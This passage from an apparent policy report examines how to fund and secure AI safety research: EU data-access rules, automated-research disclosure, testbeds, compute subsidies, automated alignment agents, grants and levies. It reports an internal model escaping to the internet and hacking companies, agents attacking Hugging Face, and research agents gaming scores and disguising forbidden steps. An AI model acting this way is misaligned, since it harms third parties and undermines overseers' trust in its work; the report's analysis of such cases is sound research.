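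The right to public data is older, and researchers have had some success enforcing it. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give a non-profit access for a study of the Hungarian elections, and confirmed that researchers can sue in their own country. X later promised free access and faster decisions, and the Commission accepted these promises in July. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) doubts that they will last and notes that the Commission disclosed few details.

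Regulators may still be able to run such a system despite the slow start. France's committee on statistical confidentiality handles nearly 750 requests a year and gives access to 579 sources of government data, according to Alliancy. But it deals with public bodies, which have less reason to resist than a company facing criticism. Speed also matters more for AI, because a developer might replace a model that researchers want to study in less than ten months, and researchers still had no data more than ten months after the route for internal data opened.

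### Whether Article 40 reaches AI developers

Article 40 applies to AI developers only through the very large online services they run. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI assistant to be designated (Mondaq, *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*), and other assistants that search the web could follow. Google was already covered through its search engine, which is why AlgorithmWatch could ask about AI Overviews.

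It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. The designation rests on ChatGPT's web search, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators agree, researchers could plausibly request records of how ChatGPT answers distressed teenagers. They might also get some information about training data, since that data affects the answers people see.

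Article 40 probably does not cover logs of agents doing research inside OpenAI or near misses in internal tests, because both concern the company's own work and not a service to the public. A developer with a dangerous model but few European users has no duty under the article, because the threshold depends on the number of users. The Commission is reviewing which services the act should cover and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*.

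Compelled data may also be wrong or incomplete, because the company being studied supplies it. A Commission official quoted by Alliancy recommends checking it against advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents. Researchers studying AI agents inside a company would have far fewer outside records to check the data against.

### Disclosing the automation of AI research

In August 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* proposed rules for some of the data that Article 40 does not cover. Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote the report for the Institute for Progress after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

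The public evidence conflicts. Anthropic's own testing suggests that capabilities are improving faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent testing showed no recent speed-up as of August. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also judges existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting automation, and cautions that new data could be hard to interpret too.

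The institute lists five kinds of information that companies should disclose, and recommends a legal duty for only two of them.

| Information | Example | Recommended route |
|---|---|---|
| General AI capabilities and the science behind them | How much capability extra training compute adds | Voluntary publication |
| AI systems' ability to do AI research | Scores for designing and running experiments | Voluntary publication |
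| A company's own use of AI in research | Compute spent on experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed | Voluntary publication |
| Risk management and incidents | Safety plans for models in internal use | Law, with plans public and incident reports going to the government |
| Model behaviour specifications | The document describing the values a company trains its model to follow | Law, with public disclosure |

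California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to publish safety plans that cover models they use internally, but neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. According to the Institute for Progress, neither would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies.

Several federal bills would fill part of this gap. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. It would also require them to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models shown to be capable of greatly speeding up AI research. A third bill would strengthen protection for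 whistleblowers. The required reports would help the government more than outside researchers, who would see them only if officials published or shared them.

The institute argues that companies can safely publish more because leading American and Chinese developers probably already know the general technical facts. It also argues that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs the company's commercial concerns. It would make exceptions for recent breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack. Companies have been more open in the past, as when OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training data in detail in 2020.

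This is a good argument for disclosure, but it is hard to reconcile with letting companies decide whether to publish the most important figures. To judge the pace of automation, outsiders most need to know the amount of research that agents do and how often people review it. A company whose figures look alarming has good reason to stop publishing them. But the right measures are still uncertain, and if a law fixed them now, companies might report the wrong numbers for years. Congress could instead require companies to report on automation and let an agency revise the measures.

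### What money can solve

Public money for research data goes largely to purposes other than access to AI developers' data. In July 2026 NSF announced $83 million for data systems. The Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin will link scientific archives to computing resources, and the University of California, San Diego, will connect data and computing facilities across the country. Other awards, to universities in California, Tennessee and Arizona, will help scientists find data, reuse it and analyse it online. In these projects AI is a tool for science, and none of the six main awards is described as collecting incident reports, records of chatbot use or agent logs. The programme is national and has AI among its stated priorities, though other governments may spend their data budgets differently.

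Similar funding could do a lot for access to safety data. The six awards average less than $14 million each. Over five years, that amount would pay for ten people at $200,000 a year each and leave about $800,000 a year for secure computers. Their work would include removing personal details, documenting what each log field means, vetting researchers and checking results. A developer that is willing to share data but doesn't want to pay for this work might agree if public money covered it.

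Laws that give researchers access to data do not cover the costs. Under the EU's health-data rules, holders can charge for preparing records, and researchers need their own staff and computing. Zins warns in Alliancy that the best-funded teams may benefit most. She adds that researchers prefer to reuse existing data because collecting new data is slow and expensive and brings them little credit.

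When a developer refuses to share data, funders can sometimes pay users to donate their own conversations. For example, paying 10,000 volunteers $20 a month for a year would cost $2.4 million. If each had 50 conversations a month, researchers would get six million conversations, enough to see a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations about 60 times. Volunteers may withhold their most sensitive conversations, which would bias the sample, but no developer could veto the study.

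Most of the other data needs permission or a law as well as money.

| Data | What money can pay for | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Records of real use | Volunteer panels, removal of personal details, secure hosting | The developer's consent or a legal duty, for the full logs |
| Incidents and near misses | A neutral body to collect and analyse reports | Protection for those who report, or a duty to do so |
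| Training data | Documented open datasets for experiments on smaller models | The developer's consent or a legal duty, for a closed model's data |
| Logs of internal agents | Staff to remove secrets and run researchers' queries | The developer's consent or a legal duty |
| Hazardous biological data | Secure hosting, vetting and specialist staff | Government rules on who may use it and for what |

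The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays NASA to run a confidential reporting system for aviation near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. Pilots have a reason to report because the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A government could fund a similar office for AI incidents fairly cheaply, but developers would probably tell it little unless the law limited how regulators and courts could use their reports.

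## Where AI departs from the theory

*Old Moats for New Models*, a 2024 chapter by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj for the National Bureau of Economic Research, applies Teece's theory of complementary assets to generative AI. It concludes that "there is nothing inherently special about this domain" and that governments can treat it like any other young industry. But the chapter is about companies that want to sell AI models, while safety researchers want to examine them. For that purpose, AI may differ from earlier industries in ways that change what public money can achieve.

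### What incumbents hold

Azoulay and colleagues doubt that secret knowledge will protect the leading developers for long. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. Knowledge also spreads when engineers change jobs and when files leak. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, other people quickly built on them. By the end of the year, 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups had introduced were based on LLaMA or its direct descendants.

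They expect complementary assets to give developers more lasting protection, and describe six:

- the computing systems for training a model
- the capacity to run it for large numbers of users
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks
- training data that is not public
- the feedback that users generate, which can improve the model and so attract more users

Azoulay and colleagues predicted that a few large companies would control the general-purpose models, while newcomers would build applications on top of them, much as app makers depend on Apple and Google. The main exception would be a "rogue" giant that gave its models away to strengthen its other businesses. Meta was then promising to do this, but they doubted it would continue. Even if it did, a newcomer with the free weights would lack the computers and user feedback to develop the next model.

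Safety researchers are in much the same position as these newcomers, since most researchers get only the interface that customers use. An app maker can build a good business on that interface, but a team that needs to read a model's internal activity can't do its work through it.

The chapter also reports an encouraging case, in which an academic laboratory produced RoseTTAFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, soon after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. It could do so partly because the training data, one of the scarcest assets, was free from the Protein Data Bank, which governments had funded since the early 1970s. But the laboratory did not need any company's agreement, and it was not studying a company's products.

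### When the owner is the party under test

In Teece's examples, the inventor and the owner of the asset both want a deal and bargain over the price. A developer may refuse any price a safety researcher could pay, because the research could damage its business.

Suppose a study has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would cost the developer $50 million in sales. The expected loss is $5 million, so a fee of $1 million won't persuade the developer to take part. It would accept the same fee for a weaker study with a 1% chance of finding the flaw, because the expected loss would be only $500,000. A funder that pays developers for access therefore tends to get the studies that are least likely to find anything.

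A developer can also gain from a test. If a clean result on the stronger study would bring in $6 million of extra sales, the expected gain is $5.4 million, and the developer would agree without a fee. Azoulay and colleagues want a public testing body for AI modelled on the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, which measures the performance of new solar cells. Manufacturers have good reason to take part because a high efficiency rating helps them sell. This approach should work for tests of what an AI system can do. It is less promising for research into whether the system deceives people, where the best possible result is that nobody finds a problem.

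Developers can also limit a study after agreeing to it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes terms for evaluators working inside AI companies, warns that a developer might restrict access during a review or stop evaluators from following up a worrying finding. Too much developer control over evaluators' notes and records could also make their conclusions less credible. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, some companies don't usually reveal who their outside assessors are, so the public can't judge whether those companies chose lenient ones.

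AISI's loss of access to some models in September 2026 is weaker evidence of this conflict of interest than it may seem. The reports point to nationality as the reason, and ITPro cites British officials who saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Nothing in the reports suggests Anthropic feared what AISI would find.

Developers sometimes give outside evaluators extensive access to their systems. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these evaluators can get unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. This is far more access than an ordinary customer gets, and OpenAI agreed to it without a government facility. Apollo will study whether models could secretly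 work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward).

OpenAI was under unusual pressure when it agreed to give evaluators access. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, California was suing it, and it had promised independent assessments in an accord with the White House. It also chose the evaluators, and the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. The agreements show that a developer will supply access under enough pressure, but not that it would admit a university team whose question it disliked.

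A government can't answer a refusal by finding a competing supplier, because only the developer has the model.

### What safety research earns

A second possible difference is that those who do safety research earn too little from it for the usual bargaining over profits to take place. This is the spillover problem that Nelson and Arrow described. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) presents subsidised compute as one way to correct it. The paper also mentions a possible "safety tax", meaning that a safe AI system might cost much more to build than one prone to accidents. A developer that paid this tax while its rivals didn't would be at a disadvantage.

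Customers do pay for some kinds of safety. A company that uses an AI agent to handle its email doesn't want the agent to obey instructions hidden in a stranger's message, and a law firm doesn't want invented court cases in its filings. Azoulay and colleagues treat safety as something developers invest in to distinguish their products, manage risk and satisfy regulators. On this view, developers already have good reason to fund a lot of safety research, and public money might merely replace theirs.

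That depends on who suffers from the fault. Two hypothetical cases, each with a repair cost of $10 million, illustrate the difference.

| Fault | Value of the repair to customers | Value to everyone else | Does the developer gain by repairing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents facts in business reports | $15 million | $5 million | Yes, if it can charge customers for most of the value |
| The model helps a few users harm strangers | $2 million | $30 million | No, unless the law or its reputation gives it another reason |

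The second repair is worth more to society, but the developer has less reason to make it. Flattery may be even harder to address commercially, because some users enjoy it and would not pay to remove it.

Commercial value doesn't guarantee that outsiders benefit from the research either. If a better safety method helps a developer win customers, the developer has a reason to keep it secret. Azoulay and colleagues add that strict safety requirements could strengthen the leading companies, which already have the staff and systems to comply. They compare this with the EU's data protection law, after which the market for web services became more concentrated.

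AI therefore fits the standard economics quite well on this point. Governments have a weak case for subsidising research on reliability that customers already want, and a stronger one for subsidising research on harm to outsiders and the publication of methods that a developer would otherwise keep to itself.

### Assets that age in months

The economic case for a shared asset usually assumes that many people will use it over many years. A $5 million testbed that lasts ten years costs $0.5 million a year. If it lasts 14 months, as one set of very hard mathematics problems did, it costs about $4.3 million a year. If 50 teams share it, the shorter life raises the annual cost per team from $10,000 to about $86,000.

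A short life also reduces the benefits. The hypothetical testbed in the economic argument brought its users $7.5 million of value. If that value arrived evenly over ten years, a testbed that lasted 14 months would bring only $875,000 and would not be worth building.

In a later, more extreme case, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest test of cyberattack skills. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying "it was solved the first time we used it". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

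Almost all the cost of such a test must therefore come from building it. If ten people each paid $200,000 a year worked on the network for five months, their time would cost about $830,000, as much as nearly 5,000 runs at $168 each. A funder that pays mainly for computing time to run tests would be covering only a small part of the cost.

Zero Energy was still worth the money. It answered an urgent question, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to review their risk assessments. One clear result like that can be worth more than ten years of routine measurements. The test also still separates some models from others, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed it every time.

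The network may also have been easier to attack than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, and AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation. Nobody was defending the network. Engineers could fix some of these weaknesses and get more use out of the network.

Because a testbed's tasks go out of date before parts such as the contained environment and connecting software, it may be better to fund a standing team than a finished testbed. Suppose a $5 million testbed consists of $3 million of parts that last ten years and $2 million of tasks that last 14 months. A team that built it once and then replaced only the tasks would spend an average of about $2 million a year over the ten years. Upkeep of $0.5 million a year would bring the total to $2.5 million a year,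 about 40% less than building a new testbed every 14 months but still five times the annual cost of a testbed that lasts ten years.

AISI already works roughly this way. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that AISI has built a series of harder networks since April 2026. However, the network that was beaten on first use came from this programme. A standing team can replace tests more cheaply and quickly, but it can't ensure that the next test will last. It also needs continuing funding, which governments may find less attractive than paying for a new facility.

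Rapid ageing isn't unique to AI, since SEMATECH's research on chip manufacturing also became outdated. A private company with only 14 months to recover $5 million would have to charge much higher fees than one with ten years, and might not build the testbed at all. Ageing can therefore reduce an asset's value to society while making private companies even less likely to supply it.

Other assets age differently. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips held in a government reserve would lose value as hardware improved, though older chips still do useful work. A secure building lasts for decades, but researchers keep needing new models to study in it. Old conversation logs are less informative about current models but become useful for measuring change, much like old satellite images.

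### When safety spending speeds up AI

Some funders of AI safety research worry that ordinary scientific success will worsen the problem they are trying to solve. A method for finding out why a model fails may also help its developer make it more capable, and a computer bought for safety research can be used to train a more powerful model. Cell collections and satellite images can also be misused, but their funders rarely worry that successful research will have this effect.

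Let S be the value of the extra safety research that a subsidy produces, H the harm from the extra progress in capabilities, and C the cost of the subsidy. The subsidy does more good than harm if S > H. It is worth the money only if

S − H > C.

To see how much the use of an asset matters, suppose a government gives away $10 million of compute. Each dollar's worth used for safety produces $2.50 of benefit, and each dollar's worth that ends up advancing capabilities does $3 of harm.

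| Share that advances capabilities | Safety benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20 million | $6 million | $14 million | Worth the $10 million |
| 40% | $15 million | $12 million | $3 million | Does some good, but costs too much |
| 50% | $12.5 million | $15 million | −$2.5 million | Harmful even if the compute were free |

Real projects don't divide neatly, because the same discovery can serve both purposes. The harm also depends on what would have happened without the subsidy. If a developer would have made the discovery a month later, the subsidy brought it forward by only a month.

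Not everyone would count progress in capabilities as a harm. More capable AI could lead to new medicines or cheaper energy, and economists usually regard such spillovers as a reason to fund research. People who think AI is advancing at a good pace or too slowly could set H at zero or below. The condition matters most to those who think the ability to control AI is falling behind its power. Developers have so much more compute than any public safety programme that the programme's chips alone will hardly change the pace of progress. The ideas it produces could have a larger effect, because a developer can apply a method discovered on four chips to a model trained on 100,000.

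The risk depends on what the asset lets people do. The classification below is a judgement based on these mechanisms, because nobody appears to have measured the spillovers.

| Asset | How it could advance capabilities | Risk | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testbeds for deception or refusal | Developers make models easier to sell | Low | Publish the methods but keep some tasks secret |
| Testbeds for hacking or scientific skill | Developers train models against the automatic scores | Medium to high | Keep the tasks and environments away from training |
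| Compute | Researchers train or improve models for other purposes | Medium, rising with the size of the award | Approve projects and check how they use the chips |
| Black-box access to a model | Users copy its abilities by training on its answers | Low to medium | Limit the number of queries |
| White-box access to a model | Findings about its internals help to improve it, or its design leaks | Medium | Check results before they leave the facility |
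| Incident reports | Developers make agents more dependable | Low | Remove technical details that would help attackers |
| Conversation logs and hazardous biological data | Someone trains a model on them | Medium to high | Keep them in a secure environment |

Sastry and colleagues argue for using compute to support differential technological development, which means trying to develop technologies that reduce risks before those that increase them. A government could give compute to risk-reducing projects, such as work on defending software against attack. If the aim is to encourage particular technologies, they think this could achieve more than providing cheap compute to universities and non-profits in general.

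They also warn that subsidised compute must remain subject to oversight. They expect the overwhelming majority of academics and non-profits to use it for public benefit. But poorly supervised grants in other sciences have paid for unjustifiably dangerous or unethical experiments, and a powerful model can be unsafe even when a university builds it with good intentions. The funder of a large training run should therefore check what the run is for and what happens to the resulting model.

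Compute is relatively easy to oversee because a funder can count it and withdraw it. This is one advantage over a cash grant, although Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that economists often prefer to give people cash. Sastry and colleagues would also exempt small-scale computing from special controls, so a university team with four chips would face little more than ordinary project approval. That seems right given how little harm the team could do.

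### Research that AI systems do themselves

Theories of research funding usually assume that equipment can assist skilled people but not replace them. AI systems now do some safety research with little human help, so a funder may need to spend less on people and more on compute.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that a shortage of human researchers limits progress on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They built agents to work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers on this problem.

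In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a similar approach on ten known faults, including deception, flattery, invented facts and power-seeking. Two of the three worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the team's agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents retrained small open models, most with 2 to 4 billion weights.

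For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, and submitted its code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see each other's scores and code before trying again.

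The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the training had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The program combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together and takes a root. An agent that made no progress on one benchmark therefore got a total score of zero, however well it did on the others. The program also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

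The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with them did better than the untrained models in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, giving each up to eight hours. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents with a human idea made no clear difference.

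Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The human researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. The highest of 150 noisy scores will also tend to be too high. The comparison shows that repeated automated search can beat an untested human proposal, but it doesn't establish that the agents are better researchers.

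An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and 150 half-hour training runs would add $225 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The total of about $1,185 is close to what one researcher would receive for eight hours. It excludes monitoring, scoring and building the benchmarks.

The production function from the economic argument gives a rough estimate of how this could change a research budget. At equal prices, the best use of $2 million was to split it evenly between people and compute. If an agent could do a person's work at $4 an hour instead of $150, about 86% would best go to compute for experiments and most of the rest to running agents. Output would only roughly triple, even though each dollar spent on labour would buy 37 times as much, because experiments would become the bottleneck. This calculation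 assumes that an hour of an agent's work is as good as an hour of a person's, which the study doesn't show.

Chen and colleagues later gave their paper a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The main limit, reflected in the new title, is that the agents need a fault that someone has already identified and can measure. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Benchmarks also have to change as models improve. Faults that appear only after days of work would take much longer than 30 minutes to test, so progress on safety could still fall behind progress on capabilities.

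The agents also cheated sometimes. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden step. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Automation is much less promising for research that people can't easily check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that it could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if no agent deliberately sabotaged the research. Developers might then trust a new model because of safety evidence that looked strong but was wrong. Using many agents wouldn't help much if they all made the same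 mistake.

Automated research still needs people, though perhaps for different work. They have to decide which faults matter, build reliable tests and check conclusions that no benchmark can settle. Automation also makes good testbeds more valuable, because agents can make many attempts but need a reliable way to tell which ones succeed.

AI may also make safety researchers more dependent on developers. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The improved version reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Outsiders could not have run this experiment without Anthropic's help, because they had no access to the unfinished model. Even when it studies open models, a team that uses Claude agents to do its research would lose those agents if Anthropic ended its access.

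### Which conditions survive

The economic case for publicly funding a shared asset requires that the asset is scarce in a way money can relieve, that it can be shared, that it is underprovided, and that public funding is unlikely to displace private spending. AI affects these conditions differently for each asset.

| Asset | Can money relieve the scarcity? | Can many teams share it? | Is it underprovided? | Would public money add to private money? |
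|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testbeds | Mostly, by paying people to build and renew them | Yes, while the tests remain useful | Yes for checking, renewal and harms to outsiders | Probably, for work that private evaluators neglect |
| Compute | Yes, if chips are available | Only by taking turns | For teams that can't afford it, and perhaps more widely as agents do more research | Uncertain, since companies and charities also supply it |
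| Access to closed models | Only if the developer agrees | Yes, through one facility or interface | Yes, especially for uninvited researchers | Yes, if it admits people the developer would have left out |
| Developers' data | Partly, by paying for preparation and volunteers | Yes, with privacy and security controls | Yes | Yes, if the developer would not have released it anyway |

Testbeds fit the theory best, if the funder keeps paying to renew them. Compute fits less well because each hour serves only one user, but money can still buy more. Model access and developers' data could serve many teams at a modest cost, and few private funders can supply them. But they are also the assets that a larger budget alone is least likely to secure.

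## Alternatives to public funding, and who should control the assets

A government that wants more AI safety research can pay for individual projects, pool its money with other funders, accept gifts from companies, or use the law to make developers contribute, all without building or buying anything itself. These options differ in who pays and how they fail.

| Option | What it buys | Who pays | How it tends to fail |
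|---|---|---|---|
| Shared public assets | Testbeds, computing time, secure rooms and the staff to run them | Taxpayers | The asset ages, attracts too few users or has no model to study |
| Project grants | Researchers' time, and anything they can buy on the market | Taxpayers or charities | Nobody will sell the team the access it needs, or its tools decay when the grant ends |
| Pooled funds | More grants than one funder could afford | Governments, charities and companies | Funders lose interest between rounds |
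| Legal duties and levies | Access, information or safety work from developers, or cash from a levy | Developers, and through them their customers and investors | Companies do the minimum, or operate outside the law's reach |
| Corporate donations | Compute, model credits and sometimes special access | The donor | The donor leaves, or researchers avoid upsetting it |

### Project grants

Grantmakers need to know which problems a modest sum could help solve. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists what an extra $10 million over two years would achieve in each of 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. The survey went to 515 people, mostly researchers who had written papers in those areas, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated only the areas they knew, so each area got about five ratings on average.

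Each area received two scores from 1 to 5. "Importance" was agreement that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. "Tractability" was agreement that the $10 million would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the areas. These came top:

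| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 or 4 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
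| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

Eight other areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. Some involve security engineering, such as controlling access to a model's weights, protecting the keys that encrypt them, and the confidential computing behind secure enclaves. Others require a deep understanding of models, including how they reason and how to extract the knowledge they contain. O'Brien and colleagues think these areas probably need larger, multi-year programmes. The survey therefore supports grants for many problems, but suggests that $10 million would fund little of the technology for a secure facility.

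The exact ranking means little with so few raters. If one of the three people who rated weapons tests had scored their importance two points lower, the product would have dropped from 20.2 to 17.3, below everything else in the table. Most respondents were also judging fields they work in, and researchers seldom consider extra money for their own field wasteful. The answers also predate models beating new hacking tests on first use, so a good test may now cost more and become outdated sooner than respondents expected.

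The survey also did not separate grants from shared assets. A funder could spend $10 million on hacking tests by giving 50 teams $200,000 each or by maintaining one testbed for all of them. Early AISI funding took the first approach. *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology in March 2025, announced AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per project, enough for 25 projects at the maximum. If each of those teams spent £20,000 on its own test environment, the fund would pay £500,000 for 25 environments that nobody maintained afterwards. One shared environment for the same money would probably be better, unless the teams needed very different environments.

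### Pooled funds

The Alignment Project, which AISI runs, lets governments, charities and companies jointly fund grants. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026 and brought the total to over £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of that.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won grants. Fewer than one in 13 applications succeeded, but that rate probably exaggerates the shortage of money, because AISI judged most applications too weak to shortlist. Funding the other 41 shortlisted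 projects would have cost about £18 million more at the average grant of £450,000.

The grants mostly pay for things that money can buy. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere will study the rules and incentives around AI systems, which mainly takes their time. Two Stanford researchers will test a more predictable way of training models, which also takes compute. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing its own AI system. As AISI describes them, none of these three projects requires access to the internals of a closed frontier model.

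Pooling also reduces each donor's influence. If OpenAI had given its £5.6 million directly to researchers, it could have chosen every recipient. In the pool, its money pays for the equivalent of about 12 average grants, and AISI's reviewers and board assess the proposals. OpenAI could still refuse to contribute again, but most of the fund's money would remain.

The pool has been less successful at providing continuity. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. AISI later closed applications and, on its website *The Alignment Project*, described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", though it expects to run other academic grant programmes. AISI gives no reason there, so this may be a change of format rather than a loss of interest. Researchers can often wait a year for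 the next round, but a testbed may be useless after a year without maintenance.

### Making developers pay

Developers create much of the risk that safety research tries to reduce, and they earn money from the systems that pose it, so many people would think it unfair to make taxpayers pay for the research. Public funding can also encourage developers to launch services that cost society more than they are worth. Suppose a new AI service is worth $12 million to its developer and customers. It would cause $30 million of harm to other people, but $10 million of safety research would cut this to $5 million. Even with the research, the service costs society $15 million, so nobody should launch it. But if taxpayers pay for the research and nobody charges the developer for the remaining harm, the developer will launch it anyway.

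Nobody can price the harm from a real model that precisely. A simpler policy is to charge every developer a levy and spend the money on shared research. The sums could be large compared with current public budgets. Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. A 1% levy on that alone would raise $120 million, or about £90 million. A company also could not stop paying the levy because it disliked the results, as a donor could.

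A levy on all spending charges careful and careless developers at the same rate, and it makes safety work more expensive. Some economists have therefore considered a tax on GPUs, but its effect on safety is hard to predict because developers also use GPUs for safety work.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2023 model by Jensen and colleagues that suits this problem. In the model, developers race each other, buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. In a simplified example of such a race, a tax doubles the price of compute, and every developer buys half as much but divides it as before. If performance is proportional to compute and safety rises with its square root, performance falls to 50% of its old level and safety only to 71%. The resulting models are weaker but safer relative to their performance. If safety is instead proportional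 to compute and performance rises with its square root, safety falls further than performance, and the tax may make the race more dangerous. Real developers would probably also change how they divide their compute, which could strengthen or reverse either effect.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

A law could instead require developers to use more of their own compute for safety. In 2023, OpenAI voluntarily pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to research on aligning superintelligent AI. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has proposed minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. In a November 2026 preprint, Gan considers which of a developer's other activities should give up the extra compute.

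The model divides a developer's compute between capability research (x), safety research (s) and serving customers (i), so that

x + s + i = 1.

The baseline shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The model covers a period of rapid progress from automated programming to AI that outperforms top human experts. At the baseline shares, this takes 18 months. Capabilities advance at the rate

pace = φ × √(xK),

where K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, and φ rises as better models speed up research. The danger of losing control of AI rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe while limiting both the service that customers lose and the delay to new capabilities.

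Under the formulas, moving ten percentage points of compute from customers to safety would cut customers' share from 45% to 35% without delaying new capabilities. Gan's baseline values services by the square root of compute, so customers would lose about 12% of the value. Taking the compute from capability research instead would cut that share from 50% to 40%. Progress would slow by about 11%, and the period would last roughly 19.3 months instead of 18. Safety researchers would have more time to prepare for each new capability, but people would live with each dangerous model for longer and wait longer for better ones.

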